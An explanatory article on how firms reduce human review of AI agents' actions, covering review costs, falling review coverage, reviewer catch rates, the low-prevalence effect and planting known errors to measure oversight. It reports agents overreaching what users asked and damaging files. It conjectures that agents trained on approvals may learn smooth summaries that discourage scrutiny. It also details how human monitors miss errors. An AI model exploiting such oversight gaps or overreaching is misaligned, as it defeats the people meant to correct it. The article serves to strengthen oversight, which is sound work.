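# Cutting human review of AI agents from every action to a sample

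## How people review an agent's work, and why firms cut back

Human review of AI agents means having people check what an agent does, before or after its work takes effect. A firm that uses an agent for refunds, customer messages or code usually has someone check everything at first, and later only the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest. The share of an agent's actions that a person checks is called review coverage. Lowering it saves a lot of money but lets through some wrong actions that a reviewer would have stopped, and it is hard to know how many.

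*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a large language model plus surrounding software that runs a loop of planning a step, acting with the available tools, observing the result and repeating. If a customer asks about a refund, a chatbot without the loop can give a wrong answer, while an agent with access to the payment system can send the money.

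In review, an action is one thing the agent does that a person can judge right or wrong, such as a refund, a reply or a code change. A refund may take many smaller steps (looking up the order, reading the policy, calling the payment system), and approving each step is much more work than approving the refund. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions with the AI developer's coding agent, Claude Code, each instruction from a person set off around ten steps on average, and sometimes over a hundred.

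### Four ways to arrange review

In an invented example, a refunds agent closes 10,000 cases a week and gets 100 wrong, 2 of them severely. A person takes 3 minutes to review a case, at a cost of $2. Software gives each case a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the agent's decision is to be right. Of the 10,000 cases, 1,000 score below the firm's threshold, and 50 of those are wrong. The other 9,000 score above it, and 50 of those are also wrong, including both severe errors.

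Under approval before action, the agent prepares the refund and waits until a person says yes. This is the only arrangement in which a person sees every wrong refund before the money leaves the firm's account. Customers wait longer, however, and a reviewer who approves without checking (rubber-stamping) stops no errors. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who approves an overall plan cannot catch a mistake in one low-level step, and an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The research firm Gartner, whose guidance appeared in Japanese in ITmedia's *AIエージェントワークフローに人間のチェックをどう組み込むか* (2026), would keep approval for cases where a wrong action does more harm than the delay. Gartner also describes a milder form, in which the agent finishes its output and a person releases it. That works only if the firm can reliably hold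 the output back.

Escalation means sending a case to a person when a rule, a score or the agent itself marks it as doubtful, and letting everything else go through. Gartner's triggers include low confidence, sensitive subjects such as complaints and legal matters, an attempt to act outside the agent's permissions, and amounts above a set limit. Escalation can stop only errors that set off a trigger. The invented firm's score sends 50 of the 100 wrong refunds to a person but neither of the severe ones, because both scored high.

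A random sample consists of cases that the firm picks by chance from those nobody would otherwise check. Reviewing it stops few errors. If the refunds firm reviewed only a random 5% of cases, it would see about 5 of the week's 100 errors, and in roughly nine weeks out of ten it would miss both severe ones. But the sample lets the firm estimate how often the agent makes mistakes in cases nobody checks, which it cannot do from escalated cases alone.

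Review after the fact covers actions that have already taken effect. Customers do not have to wait for it, and reviewers can work through the cases at any hour. It can prevent harm only if the firm can undo the action, and while a firm may be able to recover a refund, it cannot unsend a letter. When an agent asks a person only after taking an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to supervise while the agent is running. A refund for the correct amount looks fine to a reviewer who sees only the finished work, even if the agent opened another customer's records while processing it.

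For the invented refunds agent, a week under each arrangement comes out as follows.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Reviewer hours | Wrong cases a person sees | Before the money moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Escalation below the score threshold | 1,000 | 50 | 50, neither severe | Yes |
| Random sample of 5% | 500 | 25 | About 5 | No |
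| Review of every case after the fact | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | No |

Reviewers may not recognise a wrong case when they see it, so the fourth column is an upper limit on the errors they catch. Firms can also combine these methods. A common combination is approval for a few high-stakes actions, escalation for doubtful cases, and later review of a sample of the rest.

### The load of checking everything

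Reviewing 10,000 cases a week at 3 minutes each takes 500 hours. If a full-time reviewer spends about 36 hours a week reviewing, the hypothetical firm needs about 14 reviewers. At $2 a case, it spends $20,000 a week, or roughly $1 million a year. Each week's cases include 100 wrong refunds, so the firm spends $200 for each error caught, assuming the reviewers catch them all.

Review work grows in proportion to the number of cases. At 20,000 cases a week the firm needs 1,000 hours of review and 28 reviewers. It can double the agent's capacity by paying for more computing, but it has to recruit and train the other 14 people. The work doesn't shrink as the agent improves, because a correct refund takes as long to check as a wrong one, so the firm pays more for each error that review finds. Human oversight can also make up most of an agent's variable running costs. In The Business Times' *Human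 oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a software vendor's technology officer cites a McKinsey finding that the share was 70 to 75 per cent for one banking agent.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that too much oversight cancels out the efficiency gained by delegating, and that the quality of review can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. A firm that checks everything may therefore do a worse job of checking the cases that need it.

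### Coverage is already falling

The best evidence on how individuals cut back their review comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

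More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, but the interruption figures support it less than they appear to. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more intervention anyway. Part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions presumably trusted the tool more than those who gave up on it, so the curve doesn't necessarily show that anyone's trust grew.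 Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Watching an agent as it works may not carry over well from programming to other tasks. A programmer follows one session and can run the code to see whether it works, but nobody watches an agent process 10,000 refunds.

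Anthropic also looked at agents that other firms build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' steps on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to get right. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of steps appeared irreversible, but nearly half of all steps were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. A model made all these classifications, and Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

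The most detailed record of a whole firm is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it merges into the shared code. By April 2026 about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. The volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

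| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the share reviewed fell, so the number that no colleague reviewed grew roughly ninefold on these figures. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers may have read those pull requests carefully, but this is what one would expect if each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

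He and colleagues found no sign in reverts or follow-up fixes that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged and later undid declined slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say that they cannot rule out harm to quality, since these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limit on spending for them, so its experience may be an extreme one.

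Review is also thinning in volunteer projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, reports that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. The remaining reviews may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

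*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of firms that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said their firms allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year. In August, 56% said so. Differences in who answered probably explain part of the 19-point drop, but it also suggests that some firms are having second thoughts about cutting human review.

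### Planned cuts and silent cuts

Review coverage can fall because a firm decides to lower it or because reviewers cannot keep up. A firm that plans a cut writes a rule stating which actions no longer need a person's review, from what date, on what evidence, and what would bring the review back. Even a bad rule can be read, tested and reversed by other people. When the queue gets too long, reviewers skim, and coverage falls without a written rule while the firm's policy is still that a person checks every action.

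Suppose the refunds firm's traffic doubles and it hires nobody. Its 14 reviewers still have 500 hours a week, now for 20,000 cases, so if they clear the queue, each case gets a minute and a half instead of three minutes. A human still approves every refund, so the firm's records show 100% coverage, as before.

The company that He and colleagues studied seems to have cut back on human review both deliberately and without planning to. Late in the study, it chose to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues report no such decision behind the growth in approvals without comments. They conclude that, overall, the company kept pace by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster. In 2026, one in ten of the changes that got a human review with comments took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merging or closing, compared with 63 before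 the surge. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside output targets, and tracking which code people no longer look at.

Claude Code shows the same split among individual users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. An employer that required approval of each command could have had developers working this way without knowing it. In August, Anthropic replaced the prompts, by default on several of its plans, with an automated check that blocks risky actions and falls back to manual approval after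 three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its agent running with fewer interruptions. Still, this is a planned cut, because the conditions for returning to human approval are public and an administrator can switch the automated check off.

Unannounced cuts to review also distort the evidence a firm would use to plan deliberate ones. Reviewers who skim mark fewer errors, so the agent's recorded error rate falls even though the agent has not improved. A manager who sees only that record will conclude that the agent needs less review.

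## What reviewers catch when they check every action

To judge a cut in review, a firm needs to know its reviewers' catch rate before the cut, which is the share of the wrong actions they review that they mark as wrong. In the invented refunds example, reviewers who check all 10,000 cases see 100 wrong refunds a week. If they catch every one, then reviewing only the 1,000 low-scoring cases lets 50 more errors through each week. If they catch 14 in every 100, the same cut lets through only 7 more, because they were already missing the other 86.

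A firm cannot tell from its ordinary records what share of errors its reviewers catch, because unnoticed errors are not logged. To measure that share, someone has to give reviewers cases and know beforehand which ones are wrong.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic tested whether reviewers catch dangerous commands in Claude Code before making its automated check the default, and published the results in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

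Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

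About one command in ten got past both the testers and the software. The testers would also have added little as a second check after the software, since they stopped only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands it let through. That is well below their overall rate, so the commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

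The 13.6% may not apply to a firm's own reviewers, because the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone whose production database is at stake has more reason to read a command than someone paid to finish a session in an environment built for a study, so the true figure for ordinary developers could be much higher. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. The result could therefore mean that everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of catching such a command, or that about a seventh of people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch almost none. The difference matters to a firm because in the second case it could choose its reviewers better. The fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different testers, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

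Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it chose the commands. Its check is built to stop clearly dangerous commands. Its article gives no figure for how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocks everything would score 100%. Still, the 14% would need a very large correction to become a catch rate that a firm could rely on.

Anthropic's data from real use points the same way. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

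In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Users can reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But it does show that the same group of users will push back when they can read what they're being asked to approve and the decision matters to them.

A prompt to approve a single command often doesn't give reviewers enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code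 the script contains. Refund reviewers would have the same trouble if their screen showed the customer's name and the amount but not the order.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Prevalence is the share of wrong actions among those a reviewer sees. For the invented refunds agent it is 1%, which is low enough to be a problem by itself, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

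The classic demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare is a mock baggage check by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Twelve observers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% of the images did. In the 1% condition, each observer searched 2,000 images containing about 20 tools.

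These were volunteers in a laboratory, and experts might do better. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this on radiologists at a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms with known answers to the normal workload, 50 with cancer and 50 without, slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Fourteen radiologists read them as part of their daily work, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

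The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were visible to a trained reader who expected to find something.

Evans and colleagues could not vary prevalence alone, because the clinic and the laboratory differ in other ways, and the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. If anything, people would probably try harder when they believe the patients are real. The 30% miss rate also overstates how often radiologists miss cancers in general, because some of the test mammograms came from women whose cancer an earlier reader had missed.

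The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence of an error when errors are rare. A reviewer who has seen 99 correct refunds in a row expects the next to be correct too, and needs a stronger sign of trouble before marking it wrong. Reviewers who work this way should also raise fewer false alarms. The radiologists did wrongly flag fewer healthy cases in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% against 27%), though the difference was not statistically significant. This way of thinking is sensible most of the time, but it makes reviewers more likely to miss the rare errors they are paid to find.

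Reviewers are most likely to miss the severe errors, because they are so rare. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may be because players were less familiar with the rarest items. The refunds agent makes 2 severe errors in 10,000 cases, or 0.02%, so a reviewer who handles 700 cases a week would see one about every seven weeks.

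Telling reviewers to slow down probably won't fix this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect in the laboratory, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms.

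Raising prevalence does seem to help people reviewing AI agents, although they still let a lot through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the 18 went beyond what the user had asked for, a prevalence of 39%. The participants who approved each action individually let through 96 of 238 such actions, so they caught about 60%, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Prevalence can't explain all of that gap, since Yan's participants also saw everyday actions in plain language and had only 18 decisions to make.

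Cutting review also changes how common errors are among the cases reviewers see. Of the 1,000 refunds that score below the threshold, 5% are wrong, so reviewers who check only those may catch a larger share of the errors they see than they did under full review. In a random sample of the other 9,000, about 0.6% are wrong, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors there.

### Attention drifts

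A reviewer can also miss an error because they aren't paying attention. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study looks like inattention, but the testers could equally have still been paying attention but learned over 50 harmless prompts that the next was likely to be harmless too.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tried to separate the two. They analysed data from 60 people who had each searched 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls on a screen. The T was present in 10% of searches for 27 of them and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else.

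People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, especially in the group for whom targets were rare. There were also signs that minds wandered more often in that group. Once the researchers took mind wandering into account, prevalence added little to their predictions in most of the analyses. On this evidence, boredom explains much of the low-prevalence effect.

Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to boredom, because some of their comparisons were close and two decades of earlier work point to other causes too. Their experiment randomly assigned people to rare or common targets but could not randomly assign daydreaming, so some people may have lost interest because they were bad at the task. Spotting a T among Ls is also much simpler than spotting a refund that breaks a clause in the returns policy, which a distracted reviewer is unlikely to notice by accident.

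Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts may not improve attention, even if boredom is the main problem. One group wrote its own standing rules for what the agent could do, and the number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person. That group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had personally approved 133. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so the extra approvals may have another cause, such as a feeling that the rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

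### Trusting an agent that is usually right

A refunds reviewer who approves every case without reading it is right 99 times out of 100. Reading a case carefully takes 3 minutes, so they would spend five hours reading for each error they could catch. Even a conscientious reviewer will notice after a few weeks that checking rarely changes anything.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less to gain from effort as the AI system they work with improves. At some point, their lost attention can outweigh the benefit of the better system. Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations, and varied the quality of those recommendations. According to an account by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely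 to pick its recommended candidate automatically. Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about the experiment, says recruiters with the high-quality AI also made worse decisions than those with the weaker one.

This does not mean firms should buy a worse agent. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reasonably asks whether a recruiter might do better by not paying attention. If the system judges candidates more accurately than the recruiter does, a recruiter who simply follows it will make better choices on average than one who keeps overruling it. But a firm that pays for review already has the agent's decision. It wants the reviewer to find the cases where the agent is wrong, and a reviewer who always agrees with the agent finds none.

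In an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, run with Boston Consulting Group, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* found that AI improved work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked about as hard. Mollick describes one problem that the researchers built around a tricky statistical issue and misleading data. Consultants got it right 84% of the time without AI and 60 to 70% of the time with it. A plausible wrong answer evidently made capable people less likely to reach the right one. The consultants were using the AI as an assistant, not reviewing an agent's finished work, so the numbers don't carry over to refunds.

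More recent studies involve agents directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent while sensors tracked their gaze and heart rate. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that caused a visible failure, or had a defect that passed every automatic check. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were highly confident when they missed them.

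Over-trust only partly explains why participants missed the defect. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, and others found evidence of it but misread it. These participants were making an effort, and a refunds reviewer could fail the same way by confirming that the amount matches the order without asking whether the item was returnable. Over-trust did come up in interviews before the experiment, where one regular user of AI tools said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

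*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for people supervising agents that operate a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate at judging whether the agent had done the job correctly. A firm will therefore learn little about how much its reviewers catch by asking how confident they are.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the damage builds up over months. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A refunds clerk who used to decide cases and now only approves them will slowly forget the policy's odd exceptions, where the agent is most likely to go wrong. The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often use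 people's approvals as a training signal, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage a closer look.

The first half of that argument is better supported than the second. Skill loss under automation has a long research record, although much of what the paper cites concerns other kinds of automation or relies on self-reports. The feedback loop is a conjecture, which the paper labels "potential". The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to treat search results with some caution. It argues that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often several steps into a plan that is already running. That makes adapting harder but not impossible. Developers who have had one bad experience with an agent may well read more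 carefully afterwards, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees did after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Reviewers are more likely to approve an action when bad actions are rare, when their attention wanders, when they trust the agent too much, or when they skim a long queue. Agents that make mistakes at very different rates can therefore all have high approval rates.

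The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct actions that reviewers reject by mistake. The share of actions that reviewers reject is then

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

A firm sees only the total number of rejections. Even if reviewers never reject a correct action, so that *f* is zero, the firm knows the product of *p* and *c* but not either one alone. Suppose reviewers at the invented refunds firm reject 14 of the week's 10,000 refunds, an approval rate of 99.86%. The firm's actual agent, with 100 wrong cases and reviewers who catch 14% of them, would produce that record, and so would two quite different agents.

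| Wrong refunds a week | Catch rate | Rejected | Approval rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 14 | 99.86% | 0 |
| 100 | 14% | 14 | 99.86% | 86 |
| 280 | 5% | 14 | 99.86% | 266 |

The agent in the bottom row makes twenty times as many errors as the one in the top row. If the agent's errors rose from the middle row's level to the bottom row's while its reviewers grew more tired, the weekly report would not change.

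The 97% approval rate in Claude Code also doesn't show by itself whether users read the prompts. Anthropic says most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands, and careful and careless users alike would approve nearly all of those. The experiment with the dangerous commands does suggest that many people aren't reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

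A firm has to measure the catch rate directly, for instance by planting known wrong cases in the queue, to tell whether the agent is accurate or the reviewers are inattentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes tracking how long people spend on each review. If the time falls while approvals hold steady, or does not rise when the cases get more complex, attention is probably slipping. The paper acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure tends to stop working once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave each refund open for three minutes without checking it.

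## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is a case that a firm knows is wrong and puts into the review queue to see whether anyone catches it. Software engineers call this a seeded error. Because the firm knows how many errors it planted, the share that reviewers mark as wrong directly estimates their catch rate. The firm can then estimate how many real errors the same reviewers let through.

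### Setting up the test

The best planted errors come from the firm's own past mistakes. The invented refunds firm could collect wrong refunds from complaints, chargebacks, audits and earlier reviews. If it used only the ones its reviewers caught, the test would be too easy. A wrong refund that got through review and surfaced three months later in an audit is more useful. Someone also has to determine the right answer for each old case beforehand. Reid and colleagues recommend evaluating such cases with enough time and resources to be sure, then comparing the verdicts with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

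Staff then turn each old mistake into several new cases by changing the customer, item, date and amount but keeping what was wrong. The agent should write the accompanying explanation itself, because reviewers will notice a different style. Some cases should have something missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may differ from AI systems, but a refund with no record that the item came back seems easier to overlook than one for the wrong amount.

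Software adds the planted cases to the queue at random points, on the same screen as everything else. Staff should know that the firm does this but not which cases are planted. Reviewers would soon discover a secret programme and would have good reason to be angry.

For each planted case, the firm records whether the reviewer rejected it and why. A reviewer who rejects a refund because the photo is blurry, when the real problem is that the return window had closed, was right only by luck. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of automated checks that accounted for such rejections. The researchers planted 65 defects in scientific code and had a language model read the reason for each rejection at code review to see whether it named the planted defect. The reason named the defect in 44 of 46 cases. They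 also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect to see how often the checks objected to them. The refunds firm already has plenty of clean cases, because 99% of its refunds are correct, but someone has to recheck the rejected refunds to count how many the reviewers rejected by mistake.

As soon as the reviewer decides, the screen should reveal that the case was planted and, if they missed it, what was wrong.

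No one must be paid when a reviewer approves a planted refund. The safest design uses a record with no live payment attached and gives the payment system a list of planted cases that reviewers cannot see. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its test of permission prompts. The firm also has to keep planted cases out of its accounts, its statistics on the agent and any data it uses to train the agent. Otherwise, 30 planted errors that reviewers catch will look like 30 new mistakes by the agent.

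### Estimating what reviewers miss

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that programmers could seed a program with known faults and use the share that testers found to estimate how many real faults remained. Ecologists already counted fish in much the same way, by a method called capture-recapture. They net some fish, tag them, put them back and net again later. If the second net brings up a tenth of the tagged fish, it has probably brought up about a tenth of all the fish. Planted errors are the tagged fish, and the formula is

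real errors present ≈ real errors found ÷ catch rate

*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a university course page, gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones. If they also found 73% of the real faults, the program started with 300 real faults and 81 are still undetected.

Suppose the invented refunds firm draws 450 cases at random from the 9,000 above its confidence threshold and mixes in 50 planted errors. Reviewing all 500 takes 25 hours and costs $1,000, including $100 for the planted errors. The reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, an estimated catch rate of 60%. They also find 2 real errors. Dividing 2 by 0.6 gives an estimate of about 3.3 real errors in the sample. The 450 cases are a twentieth of the 9,000, so the firm estimates that the 9,000 contain about 67 errors a week. The true number, which the firm doesn't know, is 50.

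Both counts behind that estimate are small. With 30 catches out of 50, the 95% interval for the catch rate (the range of values reasonably consistent with the result) is about 46% to 72%. Reviewers found 2 real errors in the sample, but by chance they could easily have found none or five.

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated errors a week in the 9,000 |
|---|---|
| None (best estimate) | 67 |
| The catch rate only | 55 to 87 |
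| The number of real errors found only | 8 to 240 |
| Both | About 8 to 250 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from finding only 2 real errors. Planting 500 errors instead of 50 would hardly narrow the range, but reviewing more real cases would. If the firm repeated the exercise for twelve weeks and got the same proportions, it would find 24 real errors, and the range would shrink to about 43 to 100. That holds only if neither the agent nor the reviewers changed during those weeks.

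The 60% applies only to the queue in which the firm measured it. With 50 planted errors among 500 cases, about one case in ten is wrong, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. This raises the catch rate for real errors in the sample as much as for planted ones, so the estimate for the 9,000 still works. But the firm can't conclude that its reviewers caught 60% when they checked every case and only 1% were wrong. To measure that rate, it has to plant errors during full review, before any cut, and keep them to a small share of cases. Planting fifty a week among 10,000 cases would raise the share of wrong cases only from 1% to about 1.5%.

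The formula also depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, finding 2 real errors implies about 133 a week in the 9,000, twice the firm's estimate. Planted errors that are too easy to find lead the firm to overestimate its reviewers' accuracy and underestimate the agent's error rate.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written independently to do the same job, made 408 versions with one seeded error each, and measured how long each version took to fail. Some seeded errors were extremely hard to find, as were some of the programmers' own errors, but other seeded errors were much easier. So it is possible to plant errors that are as hard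 to find as real ones, but a firm can't assume that its own batch has the right mix of easy and hard errors.

One remedy is to calculate a separate catch rate for each type of error. Say that 25 of the 50 planted refunds were for the wrong amount and reviewers caught 23 of them, while the other 25 broke an exception in the returns policy and reviewers caught 7. The overall rate is still 60%. But if the 2 real errors they found were both wrong amounts, the firm should expect about 43 such errors a week in the 9,000. If both broke a policy exception, it should expect about 143. Neither estimate includes types of error that nobody found.

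The refunds agent makes only 2 severe errors a week, so a sample of 450 will usually contain none. Planting severe errors is the only quick way to learn whether reviewers would notice them. A test with 10 planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 5, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

### Airports, clinics and data labelling

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. They use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. Many countries require threat image projection. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate (the share of projected threats they detect) have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

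Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport, where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 stored images for realism. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% of the airport's images looked wrong. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle, and others were somewhere no terrorist would put them, such as on top of a small purse. Threats projected onto loose items in a tray looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for threats inside a bag.

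Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would find, since an image with a visible flaw should be easier to detect. They didn't measure this effect, which would be hard to do because real bombs almost never turn up. They also worry that screeners might learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of weapons. A refunds reviewer could pick up a similar habit if every planted case came from an account created that morning.

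Threat image projection seems better at comparing screeners than at measuring how much they catch. Screeners who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test. Similarly, a refunds firm might doubt that its catch rate was ever 60% but still trust planted errors to show that the rate fell between March and June, provided the planted cases were equally difficult both times.

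To make planted cases more convincing, Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest putting more planted threats in cluttered bags, where they look natural, while keeping a few in trays so that screeners still pay attention to trays. They also describe systems that prepare the whole image in advance, so that someone can check its quality. At an airport this works only where the screener cannot see the actual bag. A refunds reviewer sees only the screen, so a firm can have a colleague check every planted case before the reviewer sees it.

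Medical testing uses planted cases too. US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Evans and colleagues also planted cases in their study of breast-screening radiologists. Waiting for real cases would have taken far longer, because North American screening finds only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The outcome of a missed cancer may also take years to emerge.

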